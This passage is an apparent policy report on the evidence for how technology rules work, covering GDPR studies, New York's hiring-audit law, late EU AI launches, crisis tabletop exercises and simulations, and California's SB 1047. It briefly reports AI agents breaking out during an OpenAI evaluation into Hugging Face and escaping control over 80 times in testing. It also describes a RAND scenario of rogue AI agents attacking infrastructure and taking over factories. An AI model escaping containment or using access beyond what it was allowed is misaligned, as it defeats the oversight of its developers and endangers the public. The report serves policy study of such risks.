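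Some kinds of innovation may grow even when the number of deals falls. IAPP's *Academic report* cites a finding that investment in European start-ups working on privacy and security rose by 50% after the GDPR. The same news item puts the overall fall in investment at 36%, well above the publisher's figure, so the 50% needs some caution too. But a rise is plausible, since firms that have to protect data will pay for help. AI rules could similarly create demand for companies that test and audit models.

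### The dispute over missing apps

The largest estimate of losses from the GDPR comes from a study of mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of available apps fell by almost a million, or 32%, between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018. After the law took effect, new apps appeared at a 47.2% lower rate. Using an economic model of the app market, they estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps.

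Janßen and colleagues did not use a difference-in-differences design because they could find few apps that the GDPR did not affect. The regulation applies to any firm that handles EU residents' data, wherever the firm is based.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had deleted many of the apps itself. Google announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and was also tightening its checks on privacy policies and low-quality copies. The Oxford researchers report that the Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day, over a month before the GDPR took effect, and about half a million more by the end of April. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, saw no similar drop, though it should have if the GDPR had made a third of apps unviable.

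The criticism is strong for the apps that disappeared but weaker for those that never came out. Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which a clean-up by Google cannot explain. However, the fall began on both stores in 2017. They think developers were preparing for the law, but the market for new apps could also have been filling up. These explanations are hard to separate without a group of apps that the law did not affect.

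Their survey of 650 German app developers gives more direct evidence. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. These are shares of developers rather than of apps, and the survey left out anyone who had quit the business. Still, the results suggest that the law had a real effect, though probably a smaller one than the headline figure for apps that disappeared implies.

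Janßen and colleagues also found that apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, though this partly continued an earlier trend. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reviewed the wider literature and found that most studies document harm to firms. He also found some objective improvements in privacy but calls the effect on consumers' welfare "elusive". Researchers can easily count deals and apps, but they have no agreed measure of what privacy is worth. Studies of AI rules are likely to have the same imbalance, because delayed products are easier to observe than prevented disasters.

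### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates AI directly. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion must have an independent auditor check the tool for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says it took effect in January 2023 and enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

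For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these documents a few months later. They posed as job applicants and spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, many of which hire Cornell University graduates. Only 18 employers had posted an audit, and only 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

We cannot tell from these figures whether about 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and only one of them would be covered, depending on how their managers make decisions. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot see what it decided. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers'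 questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit could be a breach or could be legal. The compliance rate can't be calculated because the number of the 391 employers that used covered tools is unknown. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 employers used them, but 9% if 200 did.

The audits that employers published look suspiciously good. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. A ratio under 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination in American employment law. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market score below that, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The law sets no limit on bias, so an employer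 with a bad result can legally keep using the tool, but publishing the result may invite a discrimination lawsuit and so may be riskier than withholding it.

At least one company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply with the law, though it used them elsewhere. The law therefore affected deployment, but whether it made hiring fairer depends on how biased the human recruiters are.

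More audits have appeared since. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 116 public audits from the first 16 months of enforcement. The city keeps no central register, and they had great difficulty locating the audits and extracting the data.

A state audit of the city's enforcement, published in December 2025, helps to explain why employers had little to fear. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026) summarises the findings. City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but when the auditors made test calls to its complaints hotline, operators misdirected 75% of them. Officials had also failed to consult the city's technology office. The department has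 agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

The New York evidence therefore shows more about how easily a disclosure law can fail than about how it affects hiring. Nobody recorded how biased the tools were before 2023, so researchers have no baseline for a difference-in-differences study. Even a complete set of audits might be hard to compare, because the city's rules largely let auditors decide how they get access to a tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). Fisher Phillips, a law firm, describes state bills that would end employers' discretion over coverage and let applicants sue the tools' developers and vendors as well as employers.

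### AI products that reach the EU late

The most visible sign of regulation affecting AI models is that some products reach the EU months after the United States. Google opened its chatbot Bard to most of the world in May 2023 but not to the EU until July, after Ireland's data-protection regulator complained that Google had given it too little information. In June 2024 Meta paused the European launch of its AI assistant because the same regulator had asked it to delay training on users' posts. Meta released a limited version in March 2025. In July 2024 Meta also said it would withhold its next Llama models able to process images from the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

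The companies attributed these decisions to privacy and competition law, and made all of them before the AI Act's duties on model providers began in August 2025. The decisions are therefore poor evidence about the AI Act, although people often cite them against it.

The reason a company gives for launching a product late may also be incomplete. The company may need time to translate the product, be short of computing power, or hope that a well-publicised delay will weaken a rule it dislikes. Late launches usually have several possible causes like these, whereas the cause of Fable 5's withdrawal was plain because a government order came hours before the shutdown.

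Apple made its AI features available in US English on Macs in the EU in October 2024, at the same time as in the United States, but iPhone users in the EU had to wait about five months longer. The Digital Markets Act's special duties covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's. An English speaker in Dublin could use the features on a Mac but not on an iPhone, so translation cannot explain the delay, and the competition law very probably affected Apple's decision. The comparison does not show whether the law required the delay or whether Apple was using it to put pressure on the EU.

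Meta's decision on Llama also allows a comparison with Britain, where Meta planned to release the same models. Britain has kept a data-protection law almost identical to the GDPR, so the wording of the law can hardly explain the difference. Meta said it faced less uncertainty from British regulators, which suggests that companies respond to how officials apply a rule as much as to the rule itself.

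Sometimes a delay also changes the product. The Irish regulator said that Google had improved Bard's transparency and user controls before the European launch. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored it four weeks later with an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The order of events makes it fairly clear that officials caused these changes. But the changes concern privacy, so they provide little evidence about whether a regulator could get a company to fix a dangerous capability.

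These cases are also a biased sample, because journalists report when a product is late but seldom when it launches everywhere on the same day. A proper study would list every major AI release, record its date in the EU, Britain and the United States, and check whether the gaps widened when a new duty took effect.

### The study of 480 incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, started instead from cases in which AI had gone wrong. They selected 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026 from the public AI Incident Database, leaving out deliberate misuse such as scams. They used software to search the reports for signs that the organisations involved had done what the EU AI Act, NIST's risk framework and the GDPR call for. In 77.1% of the incidents, they found no evidence of the post-release monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires for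 high-risk systems.

The organisation's own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases brought the rest to light. Mumtaz and colleagues rated 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents (87.5%) as at least partly compliant with the AI Act, compared with about 24 of the other 456 (5.3%).

Mumtaz and colleagues warn against reading this as cause and effect. Organisations that monitor their systems may be better run in other ways. If a company finds and fixes a problem quietly, the incident may never reach a public database, so the 24 cases are an unrepresentative sample of the problems that internal monitoring finds.

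The association is also partly built into the coding. To decide whether an organisation complied with Article 72, the researchers searched for words about monitoring and checked how the incident was detected, so an incident detected by internal monitoring was likely to count as evidence of monitoring. The comparison is less circular, though still somewhat so, for NIST's framework, where monitoring is only one of several items. The rates there were 95.8% and 58.1%, a ratio of about 1.6.

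"Non-compliant" is also misleading for most of these organisations. The EU's postponed duties for high-risk systems have not begun, NIST's framework is voluntary, and many incidents happened outside the EU. The method also relies on what reporters chose to write. Only 0.4% of the incidents included evidence of a data-protection impact assessment, but a news story about a faulty AI system would rarely mention one. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that missing documentation may reflect limited reporting rather than a failure by the organisation.

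The study is more useful as a baseline. Someone could code incidents the same way after the AI Act's high-risk duties begin. If documented monitoring then rose among European cases, without a similar rise elsewhere, that would be some evidence that the Act had worked. The finding that outsiders detect most publicly known failures also fits the largest frontier incident of 2026, in which OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that its agents had broken in.

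### What carries over to frontier developers

Direct evidence on the effects of the new AI laws is still scarce. When Bengio and colleagues surveyed the field in February 2026, most risk management was voluntary and only a few jurisdictions had begun to make it a legal requirement, so it was too early to assess the effects of those requirements. The evidence so far on California's SB 53 mostly concerns the documents companies publish, and the EU's power to fine model providers is even newer.

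The GDPR's effects would probably not be the same size for frontier AI developers. The law hurt new and small firms most, while the companies that train frontier models have billions of dollars and large legal departments. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to large developers. A fall in investment of a fifth or a quarter would be a more reasonable worry for start-ups that build products on frontier models, if lawmakers gave them similar duties.

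Some of the lessons about behaviour seem more general. Investors reacted before the GDPR was enforceable, so frontier developers may also change their plans when a bill passes, or even when it looks likely to pass. The difference between EU and British treatment of Llama suggests that unclear enforcement causes problems of its own. The New York audit shows that officials without enough expertise can review a faulty document and approve it, which is a risk for any office that has to check safety frameworks.

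Null compliance should be less of a problem for frontier AI. The public knows roughly which companies train the largest models, and a threshold based on computing power leaves those companies less room to argue that a law does not cover them. Frontier laws also put duties on the developer, whereas New York put them on employers, who often lease their software and cannot see inside it. Under frontier laws, developers mostly have discretion over what they promise in their frameworks and which events they count as incidents.

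The comparison group is the hardest thing to reproduce. Jia and colleagues could compare thousands of deals on two continents. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and the leading American ones sell in both California and the EU, so the new rules affect almost all of them. New York's RAISE Act will offer little contrast when it takes effect, because the same companies already have similar duties under SB 53. Chinese developers are under different laws and have less access to advanced chips, so there is little reason to expect them to follow the same trends as American ones.

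Researchers can still make comparisons within a company, as with Apple's phones and computers. They could check whether a developer tests models just above a legal threshold more thoroughly than models just below it, or whether it adds safeguards in one market first. Developers choose how much computing power to use, so models on either side of the threshold may differ for other reasons. But if many new models fell just under SB 53's threshold, that would be evidence that the law had changed how companies build them.

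## Crisis exercises and simulations

Researchers use invented scenarios to study how a government would handle a kind of crisis it has never faced. Before-and-after studies cannot show this because they need a rule that has already taken effect. In a tabletop exercise, people play the officials who have to respond. In a computer simulation, researchers also program the regulator, and can run the same situation hundreds of times.

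### How a "Day After" exercise runs

RAND, an American policy research organisation, used its "Day After" format to study nuclear proliferation before applying it to cyber conflict, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. Its current series concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is, by one common definition, AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a human. Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios by October 2025, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players in each two-hour run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* has since put the number of runs in the hundreds.

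*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which 10 to 16 people play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Each player represents the interests of an assigned post but need not imitate anyone who has held it. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

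An expert briefs the players with invented intelligence reports and public information, and answers their questions. The players discuss what the events mean for national security, consider courses of action that their fictional staff have drafted, and recommend a response to the President. In the second turn, the expert presents new facts, usually bad ones, and the players decide again. The facilitator then asks what they think of their first decision. In some runs, players also work out what the government could have done before the crisis.

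Notetakers record the discussion. RAND analysts later identify the judgements it depended on, the capabilities players wanted and the plans they wished somebody had written. The published results are therefore lists of themes rather than vote counts.

RAND chose this format because it expects US policy on AGI to develop mainly in response to crises rather than in advance. The exercises are suited to finding out what a government that reacts late would wish it had prepared, but they cannot test RAND's expectation because every run begins with a crisis.

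### An attack by an unknown attacker

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, a huge cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players must decide how to respond and how to prevent further attacks while nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories.

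RAND ran the scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, players wanted different responses depending on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

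Players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

In the second turn, players in all four runs wanted to attack the rogue AI but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted a back channel to China, set up before any such crisis. In two runs they discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should help by destroying machines that might be dangerous.

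Smith and colleagues list three priorities: rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan. The demand for better attribution, part of the first priority, partly reflects the exercise's design. RAND withheld the attacker's identity and made it important, so players were bound to ask for it. Their doubts about whether the government could shut down selected vehicles and machines are more informative, because they concern its actual abilities. Even these doubts are limited evidence, because only 17 of the 50 players were current or former officials, 11 of them in the last run, and most of the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

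### A claim that the government cannot check

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of an exercise that involves no attack. Players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

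Players often recommended investing more capital in AI and relaxing energy regulation, and they saw opportunities to give companies access to sensitive or even classified data. But they disagreed about strategy. Those who feared falling behind China more than they feared AI wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

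Some of this disagreement was about values, but much of it depended on facts the players could not check, such as whether the company's claim was true and whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who expected such an advantage thought they had little time and were more willing to bypass normal government procedures. How much time players thought they had also depended on how they defined AGI, so officials facing the same simulated crisis can disagree about what responding "in time" means.

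### European officials and the open-weight model

Analysts made up much of the American groups, whereas the players in the European exercises were all senior government policymakers, 15 to 20 in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the European exercises with AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

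The officials played members of a Cabinet. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer. Acting against the company would therefore mean admitting a failure and damaging a national asset, but the government at least had a company it could put pressure on.

In the second turn, a competitor released an open-weight model with equal capabilities and few safeguards. Restricting FlowGPT would then achieve much less, because criminals could switch to a model that no company controlled. The officials lost their leverage over the developer as the threat spread. In a real crisis, persuading a developer to limit access might likewise gain only a few months before a comparable open-weight model appeared.

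The table lists the preparations that officials found missing and similar requests from the two American scenarios.

| Missing preparation | Problem in the European exercises | Similar request in the American exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed thresholds for a national crisis | Officials debated what they were facing instead of responding | A detailed response plan (Robot Insurgency) |
| Independent means of evaluating models | The government relied on the developer's own view of the risks | Rapid analysis of AI models (Robot Insurgency); a way to check technical claims (Two Moonshots) |
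| Review of national cyber defences | Officials could not tell which systems to protect first | A list of the most vulnerable infrastructure (Robot Insurgency) |
| Targeted crisis communications | Broad warnings and silence both helped less than specific advice to those most exposed | Plans for messages to the public (two runs of Robot Insurgency) |
| International arrangements that can start quickly | Negotiations were too slow for the crisis | A back channel to China and diplomatic plans (Robot Insurgency) |
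| Regular information from developers | Officials knew only what the developer chose to tell them | A framework for working with AI companies (Two Moonshots) |

A government that adopts capability thresholds also needs testers whose judgement other officials will accept. A threshold such as "a model that can attack a power grid without help" is of little use if only the developer can tell whether its model has crossed it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) warns that disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can itself block coordinated action.

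The list calls for some caution. AISI helped develop the exercises, and its main work is the independent testing that officials said they lacked. The scenario drew on the *International AI Safety Report*, and Stephen Clare worked on both. These connections do not make the officials' complaints wrong, but they mean the exercises are not an independent check on the report's view of the risks.

### Players who create their own crisis

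Players in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI, produce many of the events themselves, whereas players in RAND's exercises respond to events that somebody else has written. Two teams play states, typically the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose their policies and research priorities without knowing the others' choices, and a facilitator decides what happens as a result.

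*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024. In the games, government policy was usually slow and reactive, and instability tended to grow. Governments kept dealing with the effects of the previous generation of AI unless they regulated the pace of progress or invested in anticipating the next generation. Companies told governments that safety was important but often gave it low priority internally. Agreements to slow down usually needed top-down pressure, such as nationalisation, and players often deceived each other even after agreeing.

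Governments' slowness in the game may come partly from its rules. In the original version, each team could take only two policy actions per turn, while AI research advanced through a separate allocation of resources, so governments could easily fall behind even with energetic players. The two-action limit resembles the scarce attention of real ministers, but the designers chose it without basing it on measurements.

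The three facilitators who supplied the lessons had also helped to design the game and decided what happened in it. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from universities, training courses, think tanks and companies, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. The finding about governments therefore mainly reflects how people who follow AI expect governments to behave.

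The finding about companies seems more useful because it suggests a reason for the information gap. In a race, a company has an incentive to reassure the government whether or not its models are safe. European officials had to rely on such reassurance in the FlowGPT exercises.

### Simulated regulators

Even 43 games cannot isolate the effect of a single policy, because players and facilitators change between games. In *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025) simulated a regulator with too many reports to handle, which let them change one policy at a time. The simulated regulator receives an average of 42 reports of AI risks a month: 25 from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and five from experts. It can do only about half the work they require.

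It chooses reports by one of four policies: first come, first served; random choice; highest priority first; or a mixture of high priority and variety. Each report's priority is

priority = ln(1 + accessibility × damage)

Accessibility is how easily people could encounter or exploit the problem, on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, a user's report with an accessibility of 0.7 and a damage of 100 would score about 4.3. An expert's report of a more obscure but more serious problem, with an accessibility of 0.3 and a damage of 500, would score about 5.0 and take priority.

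Cebrian and colleagues ran each policy 100 times over 15 simulated months. The average damage score of the reports the regulator handled was 559 with highest priority first, 458 with the mixture, 205 with random choice and 181 with first come, first served. Handling the highest-priority reports first therefore meant that the regulator dealt with problems roughly three times as serious as under random choice or first come, first served.

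In another version of the simulation, people reported more or less often depending on whether the regulator dealt with their reports. Experts reported more and ordinary users less. Security problems and failures of AI systems to follow human values became rarer, but problems with content moderation and user experience came back. The regulator could have mistaken the fewer reports from users for an improvement.

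These results depend heavily on the inputs. Cebrian and colleagues set the damage scale for experts' reports at five times that for users' reports, and assumed that experts never report privacy problems or misinformation, so a policy that ranks reports by damage will favour experts' concerns. They also assumed that handling a report makes similar problems less common. A test on about 152,000 toxic ChatGPT conversations used real text, but both the damage and the cost of dealing with each case came from toxicity-scoring software. The test could not show whether the regulator's work would prevent any harm.

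Any office short of staff still seems at risk of neglecting users' reports. A regulator could guard against this by checking a random sample of low-ranked reports each month, which would also show whether serious reports were being ranked too low.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, investors, the media, a regulator and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, language models made the decisions for the developers, investors and regulator, and in others they all followed fixed rules. The regulator could see public test scores and incidents but not the true abilities of the developers' models, and it chose from a set of increasingly severe interventions.

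In one 40-month run, a critical incident caused the leading developer to lose 36 percentage points of market share in a single month. The regulator ordered an audit five months later. This delay is not enough to show a governance lag, because it comes from only one run and the researchers had built in waiting periods between interventions.

Their main result concerns private benchmarks, whose questions evaluators keep secret because developers can train a model to do well on public ones. In the runs with language models, making the benchmarks private moved scores closer to customers' satisfaction on ten of 13 benchmarks and further from it on three. Private scoring in the simulation also weighted skills slightly differently, so it sometimes rewarded abilities that the relevant customers did not need. When the researchers changed the opening set of benchmarks, two of the three exceptions disappeared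 in the runs with fixed rules.

Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses rather than predictions. They outline how to add a regulator that audits companies' safety promises and penalises companies that break them, but they have not yet run that version. It would be more directly relevant to laws such as SB 53.

### Why repeated complaints carry weight

Players' choices are weak evidence of what a real government would do, because a player who recommends confronting China will not have to fight a war or face voters afterwards. RAND also invited mainly people who already worked on AI or national security. Those who agreed to spend two hours on AGI may take it more seriously than their colleagues. Even the European exercises involved at most 60 officials.

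The choice of scenario also affects what players ask for. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. Participants gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Mengesha and colleagues give an example from American emergency planning, where 12 of 15 national scenarios concerned terrorism and the resulting list of capabilities was also weighted towards terrorism.

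Scenario writers have views about which crises matter. Smith and colleagues chose loss of control, for example, because people often describe the possible harm as very large. Several philanthropic funders, including Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn, supported the work, though RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. The Canadian think tank CIGI ran an exercise with the government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to act immediately, though it describes its findings as preliminary.

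Participants' complaints about missing tools deserve more trust than the choices they make in an exercise, because outsiders can check the complaints. Outsiders can find out whether a government has staff who can test a frontier model, but they can only guess whether a cabinet would really cooperate with China. The need to judge a model without relying on its developer came up in scenarios involving a cyberattack by rogue agents, a company's claim to have built AGI, and criminal misuse of a state-backed model. Both American analysts and European officials raised it. The same gap appeared in a real case in June 2026, when the US government and Anthropic had no agreed way to settle how serious a reported jailbreak was.

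Still, the complaints are less independent than their number suggests, because RAND used the same two-turn format in all these exercises and players facing an unclear threat will nearly always ask for more information. Players also did not have to pay for anything they requested. The repeated complaints are therefore good evidence that a tool is missing and that officials would want it, but much weaker evidence that it would be worth its cost.

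Mengesha and colleagues tried to make such lists less dependent on one scenario. For each of four kinds of threat, they looked for a scenario to fit every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intended the harm. They then rated 13 of 65 possible government capabilities against the scenarios. In most cases, they judged that a government could not use the capability in time without preparing it beforehand.

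Coordination among government institutions and joint action with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules the researchers tried for setting priorities. But when they counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis on their own, coordination among institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in use did best, at 32%. The researchers made the ratings themselves and rated each capability at most twice, so they treat the ranking as an illustration.

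A better test would give players the tool they asked for, a way to identify the attacker quickly. Smith and colleagues suggest rerunning Robot Insurgency with that tool or with better-protected infrastructure. If players who could quickly identify the attacker still could not agree on a response, the case for funding fast attribution before the other items on the list would be weaker.

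## What earlier action would have involved

Researchers and legislators had already proposed most of the tools that officials wished for in crisis exercises. Between 2021 and 2025, they called for government monitoring of AI, a permanent testing institute, incident reports, audits and emergency plans. The table gives an early proposal for each, though not always the first.

| Measure | Early proposal | Legal authority needed | Main cost to the government |
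|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI capabilities | 2021, by two researchers | Little or none | Skilled staff |
| Permanent testing institute | 2024, in a US Senate bill | An act of Congress | $26 million to $84 million a year, on IFP's estimates |
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | 2024, in California's SB 1047 | Legislation, if compulsory | Staff to investigate reports |
| Independent audits | 2024, in SB 1047 | Legislation, if compulsory | Writing and enforcing audit rules |
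| Emergency plans, thresholds and drills | 2024, by policy researchers | Mostly existing executive powers | Planning staff and officials' time |

### Monitoring AI from 2021

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, published about 15 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments measure AI continuously, much as they do inflation or road traffic. Officials would test commercial AI products for bias and reliability, follow research through published papers and standard tests, and track how much data and computing power developers used. The first steps would be small pilots, such as a national record of harms caused by AI.

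A government could have started at once, because all this information was public or for sale. NIST had already tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems in 2019. But Whittlestone, who worked at Cambridge, and Clark, who worked at Anthropic, did not want officials to have privileged access to companies' internal information. An office built to their design would therefore not have seen ChatGPT before its public release.

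Government monitoring of AI research could still have given useful warning by 2026. Whittlestone and Clark suggested, for example, that a surge in research on AI for cyberattacks might prompt a government to spend more on cyber defence. An office that had followed such research for five years could have made a strong case for repairing important software before Anthropic announced Mythos.

The office might also have monitored the wrong things. Many of the proposal's examples concern facial recognition, deepfakes and image classification, which were the pressing issues of 2021. The office would probably have had to replace most of its tests within two or three years.

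Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that, without such monitoring, new products would surprise policymakers, who would respond with "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". The export controls on Fable 5 fit this prediction fairly well, although they relied on an old law. But CAISI was already testing Anthropic's models by then, so a lack of monitoring can't be the whole explanation.

### A permanent testing institute

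In 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved an early version of the Future of AI Innovation Act, but Congress did not pass it. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that two Democratic and two Republican senators reintroduced the bill in February 2026. The new bill would give CAISI a permanent basis in law.

If the 2024 bill had become law with enough funding, CAISI could have hired and trained testers during 2025, before any model reached Mythos's level. CAISI received $10 million a year in fiscal years 2024 through 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A statute without the money would have changed much less. The White House could still have removed a director after four days and stopped CAISI's publications, unless Congress had specifically protected the director and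 the publications.

House members considered larger sums in June 2026. A bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is below even IFP's minimum of $26 million. Obernolte called it insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. FedScoop reported that a separate draft by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million a year for three years. The bill and the draft would only set how much Congress may spend, and a separate law would have to provide the money.

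More money might not have bought enough expertise. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the House in July that skilled testers could easily earn more in industry, and suggested they join the government for short "tours of duty". These tours would bring in people with recent experience, but someone who expects to return to a developer may be reluctant to criticise it.

Congress could also have given the institute too many jobs. Under the 2026 Senate bill, NIST would work on watermarks and the detection of synthetic content as well as on biological and cyber threats. An institute with the same tasks and a budget of $10 million could have spent much of 2025 on watermarks and left few people to test models for cyberattacks.

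### California's vetoed bill

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to a legal summary by Maria Bustamante, he amended it heavily in August on advice from the industry and dropped a proposed state office for frontier models. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). It also covered some modified versions of them. Developers would have had to:

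- secure the model, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol before training began;
- assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage;
- withhold the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026;
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

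SB 1047 differed from SB 53, the law California adopted a year later, mainly in its duty to withhold a dangerous model. SB 53 requires a company to follow the safety framework it has written, whereas under SB 1047 a court could have found that a company took too little care even if it had followed its own protocol. SB 1047's penalties were also larger. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, a first penalty could have reached about $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

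Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener), Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations.

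If Newsom had signed SB 1047, developers would have had to publish safety protocols from 2025, a year earlier than under SB 53. This would probably have changed little at the leading companies, which already published similar documents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that even under SB 53, developers can meet the duty to publish transparency reports with system cards that contain the required information.

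The bill's stricter parts would not clearly have changed the main events of 2026 either. If CAISI considered Fable 5's safeguards "extraordinarily strong", as Anthropic reports, the state would have struggled to call the model's risk unreasonable. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, and the bill's ban on using dangerous models exempted training and "reasonable evaluation". OpenAI might have argued that the exemption applied, and the state might have argued that an evaluation with such poor isolation was not reasonable.

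The courts or the federal government could also have blocked SB 1047. The bill's own text gave precedence to federal law, and President Trump signed an order against state AI laws in December 2025. SB 53 has survived so far, but a stricter law would have given its opponents more reason to challenge it. Some developers might have withheld products from California, as they have from the EU.

### Incident reports, whistleblowers and audits

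After the veto, Newsom asked academics at Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for advice on what to do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a system in which developers must report incidents and users may. It suggested starting with a short, precise list of harms and expanding it as reports came in, because a vague definition would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones.

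The government needs staff to read and investigate the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the federal system for reporting cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years. That system covers critical infrastructure across the economy, so one for a few frontier developers should cost far less.

Such a duty could have mattered for OpenAI, which told California that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If some of these incidents happened well before July 2026, prompt reports might have led officials to ask how well OpenAI isolated its agents. SB 1047 would have counted a model acting on its own, rather than at a user's request, as an incident, but only if this increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could therefore have decided that many of the cases did not count.

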